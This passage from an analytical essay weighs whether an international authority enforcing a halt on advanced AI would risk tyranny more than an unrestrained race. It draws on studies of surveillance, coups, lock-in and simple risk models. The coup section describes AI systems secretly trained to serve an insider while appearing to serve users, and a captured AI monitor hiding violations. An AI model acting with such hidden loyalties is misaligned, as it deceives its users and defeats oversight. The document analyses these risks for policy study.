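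The best evidence that AI surveillance can strengthen a government against its own citizens comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined records of almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news data on 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. After unrest in an area, local authorities bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras.

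Showing that the purchases reduced later unrest is harder, because places that buy cameras may differ from places that don't. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, since people are more likely to protest on fine days. Good weather led to less unrest where the authorities had previously bought more of the technology than it did elsewhere.

Government contracts for facial recognition also helped the suppliers, which produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for commercial customers, in the two years after winning one. Unrest led to contracts, the contracts supported better technology, and the technology helped suppress further unrest. Kilian worries about this kind of feedback loop, though this one began with protests rather than a safety policy.

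The weather comparison rules out some other explanations, but not all. Areas that bought facial recognition may also have improved their policing in other ways. If the authorities censored news more effectively at the same time, unrest would seem to have fallen more than it did. Since China was already an authoritarian state, the study shows how such technology can strengthen a dictatorship, but not how it could turn a democracy into one.

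*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a later paper by the same team, counts 201 facial recognition export deals by Chinese companies and 128 by American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years when they had unrest at home. These purchases tended to coincide with a decline in the quality of the buyers' institutions but did not necessarily cause it, since a government that was already becoming more repressive would have had its own reasons to buy the technology.

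### A world authority that nobody can leave

Bostrom warns that global governance could create a single point of failure. If a destructive ideology or a special interest group captured a world government, that government might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live.

People under bad governments have usually been able to look abroad for a refuge or an example. Millions of East Germans left for the West before their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and those who stayed could see that West Germans were richer and freer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that nobody could "vote with their feet" against a world government. It also argues that voters, who often know little about national politics, would know even less about world politics, since having one vote among billions would give them little reason to learn more.

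A small group can also seize the controls of dangerous weapons in a crisis. In August 1991, hard-line officials tried to overthrow the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Bostrom records in a note that the plotters at one point held all three of the briefcases used to authorize a nuclear attack. Other countries could still deter them with their own weapons. If a world authority had the only nuclear weapons, no one outside it could deter whoever seized them.

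One reply is that an authority over AI need not be a world government. An agency that approves training runs has no reason to control schools, newspapers or elections, and its member countries can keep their own armies. Those countries could still differ in nearly every other way, so people could compare how well they worked and move between them.

International bodies can also hold real power and still let members leave. European Union law takes precedence over national law in the areas it covers, but Britain left in 2020 after a referendum. An AI treaty could not offer quite the same freedom. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country could withdraw, but other countries could attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence. The authority's narrow scope would protect people from most abuses, but they could not escape its rules on AI. If AI became essential to the economy and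 the military, those rules might matter more than many ordinary laws.

Making the authority democratic might help, depending on what voters wanted. In *AGI and World Government* (2026), Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites a survey of 24 countries. Overall, 64 per cent of respondents thought the military or a strong leader could govern their own country well, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project. Forethought therefore prefers a coalition of democracies to a global democracy. But respondents were not asked how they would want an international agency governed, and a coalition that excluded most of the world would have to persuade those outside it that it was not preparing to rule them.

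### An enforcer that exempts itself

The enforcer might need an exception to its own rules to do its job. Bostrom suggests that a global institution that had abolished national nuclear arsenals might keep some weapons itself, to deter states from rebuilding theirs. An AI agency could make a similar argument for keeping the most capable model, which it might need to detect hidden projects, review code that no human could understand, or defend itself against a country that had cheated.

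Such exceptions can last a long time. The five recognized nuclear powers promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but they all still have nuclear weapons more than fifty years after it took effect. The treaty has nonetheless helped to limit the number of nuclear states, so an unequal rule can be worthwhile. But the treaty did not create a monopoly, because the five powers could deter one another.

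A single enforcer with the only advanced AI might pull further and further ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a simple model in which two economies follow the same path, but one started earlier. If the size of an economy at time t is eᵗ, it grows at a steady rate, and the leader always stays the same number of times larger. If its size is e raised to the power t², growth accelerates and the gap widens. With a head start of one unit of time, the leader's economy would be larger by these multiples:

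| Time | Steady growth | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.7 | about 150 |

The laggard in the last column grows as fast as the leader did at the same stage, but it falls further behind because the leader has already reached a faster stage. The model leaves out copied ideas, attacks by frightened rivals, and shortages of energy and materials, any of which could narrow the gap. It shows how a temporary exemption could become a permanent advantage, but not how likely that is.

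Forethought describes a possible outcome in which the board of the first project to build AGI becomes a world government without anyone choosing it for that role. The board would decide whom the system obeyed. If the system then improved very quickly, the board might be able to automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from building a rival. Forethought says this outcome depends on AI progress being fast, sustained and concentrated in a single project.

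Other countries could try to stop such a project by threatening war or by withholding equipment needed to make chips. A large coalition would be harder to stop, because it might include every country in the supply chain and leave fewer opponents outside. But each member could resist from within if the others tried to take over. Adding countries therefore replaces outside checks with inside ones, which help only if the members have real control over the AI and not just seats on a board.

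Secrecy would make any exemption harder to challenge. If a discovery were dangerous enough, the enforcer might have to forbid it without explaining why. Bostrom notes that the magazine *The Progressive* published information about the hydrogen bomb in 1979 despite a legal challenge from the US government. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, objected to letting a few designated experts declare subjects off limits. Publishing bomb designs seems a reckless way to make that point, but the problem is real. Outsiders who cannot see the evidence may be unable to tell whether a ban protects the public or the enforcer's own position.

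The simplest way to keep the enforcing body from monopolizing new frontier models is to give it no exemption from the limits on training. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not reserve a more capable model for its agency, and its training limits also apply to the United States and China. That would prevent a monopoly at least until inspectors suspected that someone had secretly built a better model. The agency would then have a strong argument for building one to match.

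### Safety rules that leave few developers

Governments could also reduce the number of AI developers without intending to. Suppose licences, outside audits and protection against spies cost each developer $1 billion a year. A company with an annual budget of $50 billion would spend 2 per cent of it on these measures, while one with $2 billion would spend half. The smaller company might give up or sell itself to a larger one. Competition authorities could object, but this would be harder if officials said that fewer developers were safer.

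Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the extreme case, in which a single project does all frontier training in the West. With no Western rivals, it would have more computing power and talent than any one company has today. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing or a commercial reason to expose it. The project would also have less incentive to sell its best systems, so the rest of society might have only weaker ones.

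A single project would probably work more closely with the government, because the president could pay much more attention to one project than to five. This might improve oversight, but it would also make the project and the government less independent of each other. A president who wanted to misuse AI would have to win over only one group of managers.

The project's designers could try to preserve some competition by letting many companies adapt its models and sell the results, and by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But Forethought observes that a government could reverse these protections because they would be a matter of policy, whereas a company that shares its technology to avoid losing customers has a reason to continue even if the government changes its mind.

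Forethought's best guess is that centralization would be harmful on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power, but Forethought is very uncertain about this. Power might become concentrated even with several projects, in which case merging them would add less to the danger. The analysis also applies more to a merger than to licensing in general, because a government can require approval for every large training run and still allow several companies to compete.

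A company could reach a similar position by keeping its best models for internal use only, even if it did so purely for safety. It could use a secret model to design the next one, plan its strategy or influence politicians, while everyone else relied on weaker systems. Outside researchers would have fewer chances to discover the model's abilities or faults. Outsiders might also struggle to tell whether the company was withholding the model out of caution or for private advantage.

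Companies have strong reasons to release their models, because training is expensive and customers may leave for a competitor with something better. This pressure would weaken if all the leading companies held back together, whether by agreement or because a regulator told them to. Keeping a dangerous model private could still be the right choice, since it would stop criminals from using it. But it would leave a few executives with capabilities that the public might not know about.

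### People who can refuse

Until now, an enforcer seeking greater power by any route would have needed people willing to help. Dictators have often had more to fear from their own officials than from popular uprisings. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) examines how 303 authoritarian leaders lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as military officers removed 205 of them (about 68 per cent), while popular uprisings removed 32 (about 11 per cent).

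The Soviet coup of 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to carry out a planned assault on the Russian parliament building, where the plotters' opponents had gathered. The plotters had the nuclear briefcases, but these did not help them much because they needed soldiers who would act against their own people.

AI could remove this protection by doing the work of those soldiers and officials. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which it might help a small group take power:

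- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state could replace officers and civil servants with AI systems that obeyed him personally. He would no longer have to persuade thousands of people to break the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve them while appearing to serve its users. If the army and the government adopted the model, that person could later order it to act against them.
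- **Exclusive access.** A few people might control systems that were better than any human expert at planning, hacking or designing weapons, and could run a great many copies at once.

A plot that needs fewer people would also be easier to hide. If each participant had an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it, a coup that needed 500 people would stay secret less than 1 per cent of the time, while one that needed 20 would stay secret about 82 per cent of the time. Real conspirators choose people they trust, so the figures would differ, but replacing people with machines would still leave fewer who could warn the public.

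An AI safety agency would be a particularly useful target. Under some proposals Scher reviews, automated systems would read the code of every leading company, and perhaps also what its employees type. If one of those systems had a secret loyalty, whoever controlled it could learn every company's secrets and hide their own violations. It could do far more damage than a corrupt model at a single company, because every leading company would have to give it access.

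In a note, Bostrom considers how AI could remove two deterrents to mass killing by a ruler. Today, a ruler who tried to kill much of the population would probably provoke a revolt and wreck the economy. Neither consequence would deter him if a centralized AI police force could suppress any resistance and robots could do the work people do now. Several regimes acting this way could together devastate civilization, which Bostrom counts as a special case of a Type-2a vulnerability. But he adds that such a ruler would have less reason to kill people, because the police could keep him in power without mass killing.

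These scenarios depend on machines being able to replace nearly everyone whose cooperation matters. Armies still rely on human crews, mechanics and suppliers, and any of them could stop work. A government could buy AI from several developers, so that a loyalty hidden in one developer's systems would not extend to all of them. Developers might train systems to refuse illegal orders more dependably than a frightened conscript would, although a leader with enough access could have them retrained.

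The danger would be greatest if governments automated their security forces before deciding whose orders the machines should obey. Davidson and colleagues argue carefully that an AI-enabled coup is possible, but they have no past example from which to estimate its probability. Much of this argument also comes from one organization, Forethought, for which Davidson and colleagues wrote their paper and where MacAskill and Moorhouse work.

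### How a regime could outlast its founders

A group that seized power would still have to keep it. In his essay *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers how long a totalitarian regime could last. In extracts published on Econlib (2005), he notes that the worst regimes were fairly brief. Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China became much less oppressive after Mao's death. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to weaken or whether the world was lucky.

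He argues that a totalitarian state can last only if each new generation of leaders believes in the system. The state could protect that belief by isolating itself from freer countries, but it would then learn less from others and might fall behind its rivals. If it lets future leaders see how people live elsewhere, some may stop believing in the system and reform it once they take power.

A world government would remove this dilemma because future leaders would have no freer country to visit and no rival to fall behind. Caplan therefore regards movement towards world government as the great political danger, and any technology that solves the succession problem as the great technological danger. On Econlib in 2008, he warned that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes could be making a worse one more likely.

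AI could help a regime with succession. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and replace its officials with fresh copies indefinitely. Each copy would start with the same values, without the private doubts that a human successor may have. Such officials could make particular views and values nearly impossible to change, a form of entrenchment that MacAskill and Moorhouse call lock-in.

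Other technologies could add to the effect. Reliable lie detectors would help a regime find doubters before they acted. People might use advances in neuroscience to make their own beliefs, or their children's, harder to change. Two governments could have machines enforce an agreement so strictly that neither could escape it, even if both came to regret it. This would appeal to the designers of an AI treaty, who want promises that no government can break, but it would also preserve any mistakes they made.

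Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one remained. He admitted that these estimates involved a lot of guesswork. The comparison is the useful part, since he thought a single world government would make the outcome 250 times as likely as keeping at least the present number of countries would.

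*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, puts the risk much lower than Caplan does. One reason for doubt is that a thousand years is a very long time for any government to survive. A regime would have an even chance of lasting that long only if its risk of collapse stayed below about 0.07 per cent a year. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years, which would be typical of a regime with an annual risk of around 1.4 per cent, about twenty times as high.

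Perfect copies might not be enough for this. People have preserved the exact words of constitutions and scriptures for centuries and still disagree about what they mean. A regime's AI officials would likewise have to apply old instructions to situations its founders had not imagined, and human rulers might fight over who could update them. But these disputes would be among those who already had power, and people outside the regime might gain nothing from them.

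An unusually durable constitution could also do good. If it protected free speech, fair elections and the right to leave, people might be glad that no future ruler could repeal those protections. But the people writing it would have to be right about what to protect, and they might be writing it during an emergency. Forethought recommends making the first arrangements for governing an AGI project explicitly temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate them after a fixed number of years. The satellite organization Intelsat began with temporary arrangements in 1964, and its members agreed on permanent terms in 1971. Unlike Intelsat's satellites, however, AGI might enable a member of the project to take over the world before the renegotiation began.

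## Whether the remedy is more dangerous than the race

If one member of a joint AGI project could take over the world before its partners renegotiated the rules, the winner of a race with no rules could too. The dangers of an enforcer therefore count against it only to the extent that they exceed the dangers of the race it would stop.

### Choosing a fair baseline

A fair comparison sets a powerful enforcer beside the world that an unrestrained race would probably produce over the same period. Any body strong enough to stop a superpower looks like a long step towards tyranny when compared with today's world, which has almost 200 countries, nine of them with nuclear weapons, and several companies building advanced AI. But that distribution of power may not survive the race.

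Supporters of a treaty can make the opposite mistake, by comparing a treaty that works as drafted with a race that ends as badly as possible. In practice, some data centres would be hidden and some officials would exceed their powers, and the race could end in several ways. Barnett and Scher describe three alternatives to a halt. Companies might continue with little regulation, the American government might run a national project to dominate AI, or the great powers might hold each other back by threatening sabotage.

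The race might also produce less than its supporters hope. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. If AI spread slowly from country to country, no winner would gain much power over the others. The outcome without an enforcer would then be closer to today's world, and there would be less reason to accept the dangers of having one.

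### What victory would do to the winning country

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept the assumption that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and consider what that would mean inside the winning country. A system that could overpower China's armed forces could also overpower any American institution that stood in its way. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or one part of the national security establishment, would find a coup far easier, and democracy would depend on their goodwill.

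Racing makes this harder to prevent, because the project would have to work quickly and in secret, without public input. Katzke and Futerman think the system would need principles that override its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Working out those principles takes time and political oversight, and a race limits both. They suspect no institution could effectively limit such power, in which case the best available outcome might be a well-meaning despotism.

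They also give an example of why a government might race anyway. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they hold back. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as losing control, they will build it because holding back seems riskier.

The example leaves out the danger to American democracy, which could reverse the decision. In the example, the United States has a 90 per cent chance of keeping control of the system. Even if it did, the people in charge might end democracy at home. If the chance of their doing so is above about 11 per cent, the total risk from building is more than 20 per cent, and holding back is safer. This assumes that an American dictatorship would be as bad as Chinese domination, which many Americans might dispute.

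The argument is addressed to people who already expect a decisive advantage, which not everyone does. Rendall and colleagues report the view of James Fearon, a political scientist, that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. Others think spies would soon copy the technology behind any lead. But these doubts apply more to domination abroad than at home. Unlike China, an American opposition party has no submarines, missiles or intelligence service, so a system too weak to disarm a nuclear power might still be able to keep a president in office.

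### Whether a halt would carry less risk of tyranny

Scher and colleagues concede that their draft treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", because a government could abuse centralized AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. But they think the present course carries far more of this risk.

Their main reason is that a private company will probably build superintelligence, perhaps with help from government agencies and with little public oversight. If the system obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would have control, and hardly anything could stop them from making their rule permanent. A halt would prevent this while it lasted and give governments time to decide how to govern the technology.

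They add that the American government already has many similar powers. It conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They think narrow legal authority, multilateral control and transparency would reduce the danger from any new powers. This is somewhat reassuring about the United States, where people can challenge the government in court, but less so about the many other countries the treaty is meant to cover, some of which have no independent courts.

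The main reason, that superintelligence could make whoever controls it a dictator, fits awkwardly with Scher and colleagues' pessimism about alignment. They doubt that developers will solve alignment in time, and think a misaligned superintelligence could well kill everyone. But a system that nobody controls cannot make anyone a dictator. If there were an 80 per cent chance of losing control, controlled superintelligence could lead to tyranny in at most 20 per cent of cases, even if its owners always abused it. The warning about dictators should therefore worry optimists about alignment more than pessimists. Pessimists still have a strong reason to want a halt, but mainly to prevent extinction. They also have to count separately the risk that AI strengthens dictatorships before anyone builds superintelligence.

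The claim also goes further than the ratings that Barnett and Scher published a few months earlier. They rated the risk of a bad lock-in under a halt as medium, no lower than in a world where companies continue with little regulation, the scenario most like the present. Only the American national project received a high rating. They did not expect the lightly regulated world to last, because they thought governments would take more control as AI became important to national security. A halt would compare well if that led to a national project, but it might not if several companies and countries stayed close together in the race.

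A halt also postpones the problem of who controls superintelligence. Whoever built the first system after the halt ended might gain the same power as the winner of a race. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders could make progress on power concentration a condition of lifting the halt, which would help if those leaders did not stand to benefit from concentrated power. A full estimate of the treaty's danger has to include both the risk of tyranny during the halt and whatever risk remains afterwards.

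### A simple comparison

Suppose that the two dangers are catastrophe, meaning human extinction, and tyranny, meaning a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can realistically hope to end. Count the harm of catastrophe as 1 and the harm of such a tyranny as v. The remedy is better than the race if:

**fall in the risk of catastrophe > v × rise in the risk of lasting tyranny**

In a purely illustrative case, the remedy reduces the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 4 per cent but raises the risk of tyranny from 5 to 12 per cent. The fall is 6 percentage points and the rise is 7, so the remedy is better unless v, the badness of lasting tyranny relative to extinction, is more than 6/7, or about 0.86. Someone who thinks lasting tyranny is half as bad as extinction should therefore choose the remedy, while someone who thinks they are equally bad should narrowly prefer the race.

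Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| Illustrative case | Catastrophe, race → remedy | Tyranny, race → remedy | The remedy is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% → 4% | 5% → 12% | v is below 0.86 |
| The race concentrates power more | 10% → 4% | 10% → 12% | v is below 3 |
| The remedy prevents fewer catastrophes | 10% → 8% | 5% → 12% | v is below 0.29 |
| The race is more likely to bring tyranny | 10% → 4% | 15% → 12% | Always |
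| The remedy increases both risks | 10% → 11% | 5% → 12% | Never |

The threshold depends heavily on the baseline. In the second row, raising the race's own risk of tyranny from 5 to 10 per cent moves the threshold from 0.86 to 3, so someone who thought tyranny twice as bad as extinction would now choose the remedy. If Scher and colleagues are right that their treaty would reduce both dangers, as in the fourth row, the remedy is better however bad tyranny is.

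The value of v also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis concerns devastation, which could mean the death of 15 per cent of humanity. Unlike extinction, that would leave survivors who might rebuild. Someone might consider permanent tyranny half as bad as extinction but five times as bad as a disaster from which civilization recovers. For this person, v would be 0.5 if the threat were extinction from superintelligence and 5 if it were a pathogen that left most people alive.

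The formula leaves out the benefits that people lose by waiting. If a halt delayed a cure for cancer by twenty years, the delay would do harm even if the halt caused no tyranny. One could account for such losses by subtracting them from the left-hand side.

### How the danger grows with time

The most dangerous part of a race might last only a few years, but an enforcer has to remain trustworthy for as long as the world needs it. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone captures it for their own ends, the chance of at least one capture within n years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

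| Years | Chance of at least one capture |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |

At this rate, the risk would reach the 12 per cent in the starting example after about 13 years. Scher and colleagues think the halt may have to last for decades. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially, but are not confident it would be enough. A shorter halt gives an ambitious official less time to capture the enforcer, but also gives researchers less time to learn how to build superintelligence safely.

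Some captures might be temporary, because a corrupt director could lose power or member countries could stop cooperating. If only one capture in four led to lasting tyranny, the risk over 50 years would be about 12 per cent instead of 39. The yearly risk could also fall as courts and inspectors gained experience, or rise as machines replaced officials who could refuse orders.

A very long delay makes sense only if the means of enforcing it are safer than any government has ever been. Matthew Barnett (not the MIRI researcher of the same surname) collects several proposals for such delays in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He reports that William MacAskill suggested humanity might pause for a million years to reflect before taking irreversible steps. Bostrom once concluded, on utilitarian assumptions, that a delay of over 10 million years might be justified if it lowered existential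 risk by one percentage point. But if the enforcer had even a one-in-a-million chance of being captured each year, the risk of capture over a million years would be 63 per cent.

### Why nobody can measure the inputs

Experts disagree about every number in the comparison. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. They quote Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, who in 2023 put the probability of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization at 10 to 25 per cent. These are considered opinions, but nobody can test them against earlier cases because no one has built a superintelligence.

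Estimates also differ because people mean different things by catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues take the 15 per cent risk in their model from surveys. Median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers in a survey of more than 2,700 saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on this scale. Roussel and colleagues' definition of catastrophe includes the permanent loss of human control and the irreversible subversion of the world's institutions, which might cover some forms of tyranny. Adding a separate risk of tyranny to their 15 per cent could therefore count the same outcome twice.

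Such estimates can be hard to make even when there is a long record to study, as with the risk of nuclear war. Bostrom cites an analysis of near misses that gave the United States and the Soviet Union less than a 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis alone had carried a risk of between one in three and one in two. But the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller believed the probability had always been very low. The fact that no nuclear war happened doesn't settle the disagreement, because it could be the result of either good judgement or luck.

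There is even less evidence about a world authority. No institution has ever had the power to stop every state from developing a technology, so researchers have to rely on imperfect comparisons with national dictatorships, which had foreign enemies, and weak international agencies, which were hardly worth capturing. A treaty's effect is just as uncertain because it depends on how many hidden chips inspectors would miss and whether governments would punish a superpower for breaking it.

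A better estimate of one factor in either risk can still be useful. Governments could test whether a treaty's inspectors find concealed data centres, or find out how many people at an AI company could secretly change what its models do. Neither result would give a reliable probability of extinction or tyranny, but a poor one would be a good reason to trust the treaty or the company less.

### Starting early to prevent something worse

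Bostrom's argument that a careful surveillance project might pre-empt a worse one begun in a crisis depends on how likely the crisis is. Suppose a careful project has a 5 per cent chance of ending in lasting tyranny, and a project begun in a crisis has a 30 per cent chance. The careful project is then safer if the chance of a crisis is above about 17 per cent. If the careful project would prevent only half of the crisis projects, that chance has to be above about 33 per cent.

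Bostrom's argument also assumes that a crisis would lead to drastic action. His own account of the Cold War gives some reason to doubt this. The nuclear powers spent well over $10 trillion on their arsenals, and people lived for decades in fear of annihilation, but governments agreed to only limited disarmament. If governments responded just as weakly to an AI disaster, they would not create the worse enforcer that building one early is meant to prevent. Building an enforcer early would then be justified only if it made catastrophe less likely.

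The argument is more convincing for early limits on AI training than for surveillance of the whole population, because early limits could spare governments from having to control who runs a dangerous model, which would be far more invasive.

Bostrom says that even a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism "might be worth accepting" to gain the ability to stop Type-1 threats. This is the same trade as in the formula, but he does not say how large an increase he would accept.

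### Remedies that might fail at their own task

Bostrom describes ways either remedy might leave the world more vulnerable overall. Effective global coordination could make very effective national policing less likely, or the other way round. Leaders with strong surveillance powers might be more inclined to make foolish decisions, such as approving an experiment with a hidden danger, though he says they might also be less inclined. If a remedy increased the risk of catastrophe as well as tyranny, it would be worse than the race whatever the value of v.

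Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, suggests several ways this could happen in *Will World Government Rot?*. He argues that a world government without outside competitors would be freer to suppress dissent and pursue internal quarrels, and that a single mistake could destroy everyone. It might also decay. An inspectorate, for example, could keep its budget and legal powers for decades while losing the skill to notice a hidden project. Other countries, relying on the inspectors, might have stopped doing their own checks.

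A more competent world government would not necessarily be safer. In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries about one that pursues bad values effectively. He had earlier proposed futarchy, which chooses policies through betting markets according to how well they serve agreed goals, but he came to see that a world government could use such a method to pursue the wrong goals. Better administration would therefore reduce the risk of incompetence in an AI enforcer, but may increase the harm it does if its goals are bad.

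Some defenders of open societies and fast technological progress think a global surveillance state would lead to catastrophe. It would have to stay in power for centuries to keep preventing disasters, so it might treat every dissident as a threat to humanity. It would also have a reason to suppress harmless inventions that created powerful new industries, and to develop dangerous weapons to defend itself. Such a state would need an AI system that watched everyone and could send armed police, and losing control of that system could be as bad as the disasters it was meant to prevent.

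They also argue that being able to solve a problem does not give a government a reason to solve it. Many governments could tax pollution but subsidize fossil fuels instead, because a few industries benefit greatly and the cost is spread over everyone else. A world government could spread such costs over even more people. This is a serious objection to Bostrom's claim that effective global governance would make some problems trivial to solve. It is a weaker objection to a treaty on AI training, which would leave most industries alone, though companies that wanted exemptions would lobby for them.

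Their alternative is to invent protective technologies faster. Suppose an urn contains one black ball and one ball that makes it harmless. If people draw one at a time, they have a 50 per cent chance of drawing the black ball first. If they draw both together, they are safe. Drawing many balls at once also helps with a larger urn, but only slightly. With 100 balls drawn in groups of ten, the chance that the protective ball comes out before the black one or in the same group is about 55 per cent.

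Faster research helps more if a dangerous technology does its damage slowly. Suppose a technology has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster until someone finds a defence. If the defence arrives after 20 years, the total risk is about 33 per cent, but if faster research brings it in 10 years, the risk falls to about 18 per cent. This could be a good reason to develop vaccines quickly, but it is a poor argument for racing to superintelligence if the first uncontrolled system would leave no time to develop a defence. Safety would then depend on whether alignment is solved before superintelligence is built, and accelerating everything equally would not change the order.

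### Whether the threat justifies extreme measures

Hanson also questioned how much evidence there was for the danger itself. In November 2018, he responded to a draft of Bostrom's paper in a blog post titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The paper emphasized the benefits of stronger governance, and Hanson replied that anyone looking for new benefits should also look for new drawbacks.

He had seen no data showing that small groups could do more damage over time, with guns, poison, germs or computers. He quoted Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons were. The index rose very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small groups could do.

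This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that the world is steadily approaching a Type-1 vulnerability. It does not refute Bostrom, who needs only one future exception, which the record of weapons built so far cannot rule out. It also has little bearing on an AI race between states, because states have always had large support teams.

Hanson also worried that extreme cases lead to bad laws. Someone who can imagine an unlikely disaster that only a strong government could prevent can usually also imagine one that a strong government would cause, and it is very hard to weigh the two against each other. He concluded that improving the quality of governance might be a better priority than deciding how much of it to have.

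This advice is most useful if both dangers are remote. Scher and colleagues say many experts believe extinction has a 10 per cent chance. If those experts are right, extinction is not an unlikely extreme, and governments regularly take strong measures against much smaller risks. So Hanson and the MIRI researchers disagree mainly about how likely the disaster is.

### Disagreements about facts and values

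Some opponents of a pause would reject it even if it could work. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argues in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that governments probably cannot establish a global pause that achieves its aims. Belrose also thinks the institutions needed to enforce such a pause would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny to an unacceptable level.

Belrose calls permanent global tyranny an existential risk, and Scher and colleagues want to prevent permanent authoritarian lock-in, so they could agree completely about how bad tyranny is. They disagree about which course makes it more likely. Belrose expects the danger to come from the enforcer, while Scher and colleagues expect more of it to come from the few people who would control an aligned superintelligence. This is a factual question, but nobody yet has the evidence to settle it.

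One can also accept the case for restraint and still doubt a particular way of imposing it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would hold back AI capabilities quite a lot, despite the lost benefits. But it treats whether restraint is feasible and desirable in practice as the hard part, especially between countries. It is more optimistic about domestic regulation.

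Even if everyone accepted the same probabilities, they would still disagree about v, how bad domination by a rival is relative to extinction. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, considered the possibility that an atomic test would burn up the atmosphere and said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending humanity. For him, v was well below 1. The government in Katzke and Futerman's example sets v at 1 because it considers domination as bad as extinction. If it shared Compton's view and thought domination less than half as bad, it would accept a 20 per cent chance of Chinese domination to avoid a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

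Some people put v above 1 because they would rather humanity die out than live forever under a totalitarian state. Compton might have answered that people living under a tyranny can still love their families and hope for something better. This would not convince someone who expected most of those people to be tortured. So even a value judgement depends partly on a prediction about life under the tyranny.

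Whether the remedy is more dangerous than the race also depends on how long the resulting tyranny would last. Caplan writes on Econlib that if totalitarian regimes are short-lived by nature and not just by luck, totalitarianism probably does not count as a global catastrophic risk. Someone who expected a captured AI authority to collapse within seventy years could accept a much greater risk of capture, even if they hated dictatorship as much as Caplan does.

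People also disagree about how much weight to give future generations, so they could agree about every probability in the table and still reasonably want different things. Bostrom's calculation in favour of a very long delay counts the enormous number of people who might live if humanity survives. A person who is seriously ill today may care more about whether AI finds a treatment in the next five years.

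## Safeguards and less centralised alternatives

People who disagree about whether lasting tyranny would be worse than extinction can still agree to make tyranny less likely. In the starting example of the simple comparison, the remedy is better than the race only for people who put v below 0.86. Safeguards that cut the remedy's risk of tyranny from 12 to 6 per cent would raise that threshold to 6. Some proposals try to reduce this risk by limiting what the enforcer can see and do. Others try to prevent catastrophe with a much weaker enforcer, or with none.

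### Structured transparency

Bostrom's main suggestion for making surveillance harder to abuse is structured transparency. Several independent parties have to consent before anyone uses the system, and each user sees only the information they need for a legitimate decision. A bomb-sniffing dog is a simple example of the second part, because the guard learns whether a suitcase contains explosives but nothing else about its contents. Bostrom thought clever design and cryptography might produce a system that worked well and was fairly hard to misuse, but he left open how likely this was in practice.

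Cryptography can help enforce the consent requirement. Suppose a system encrypts its recordings with a key, a large number k. The designers choose a random curve of the form y = k + ax + bx², give each of five institutions one point on it, and destroy their own copy of the key. Any three points determine the curve, and therefore k. Two points are consistent with every possible k, so two institutions that conspire learn nothing about it. A government that wanted to misuse the recordings would have to win over three of the institutions, and passing a new law would not by itself unlock the recordings. The government could still threaten the institutions, or order engineers to build a second system without this protection.

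In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance". Such a system would suppress catastrophic dangers while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's, using mathematical proofs where possible and strong practical safeguards elsewhere. Nielsen finds Bostrom's freedom tags Orwellian, but he also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, and he is surprised by how little harm has resulted. Most existing surveillance has little outside oversight and rarely divides the work among people with different motives, so he thinks designers could still make plenty of easy improvements.

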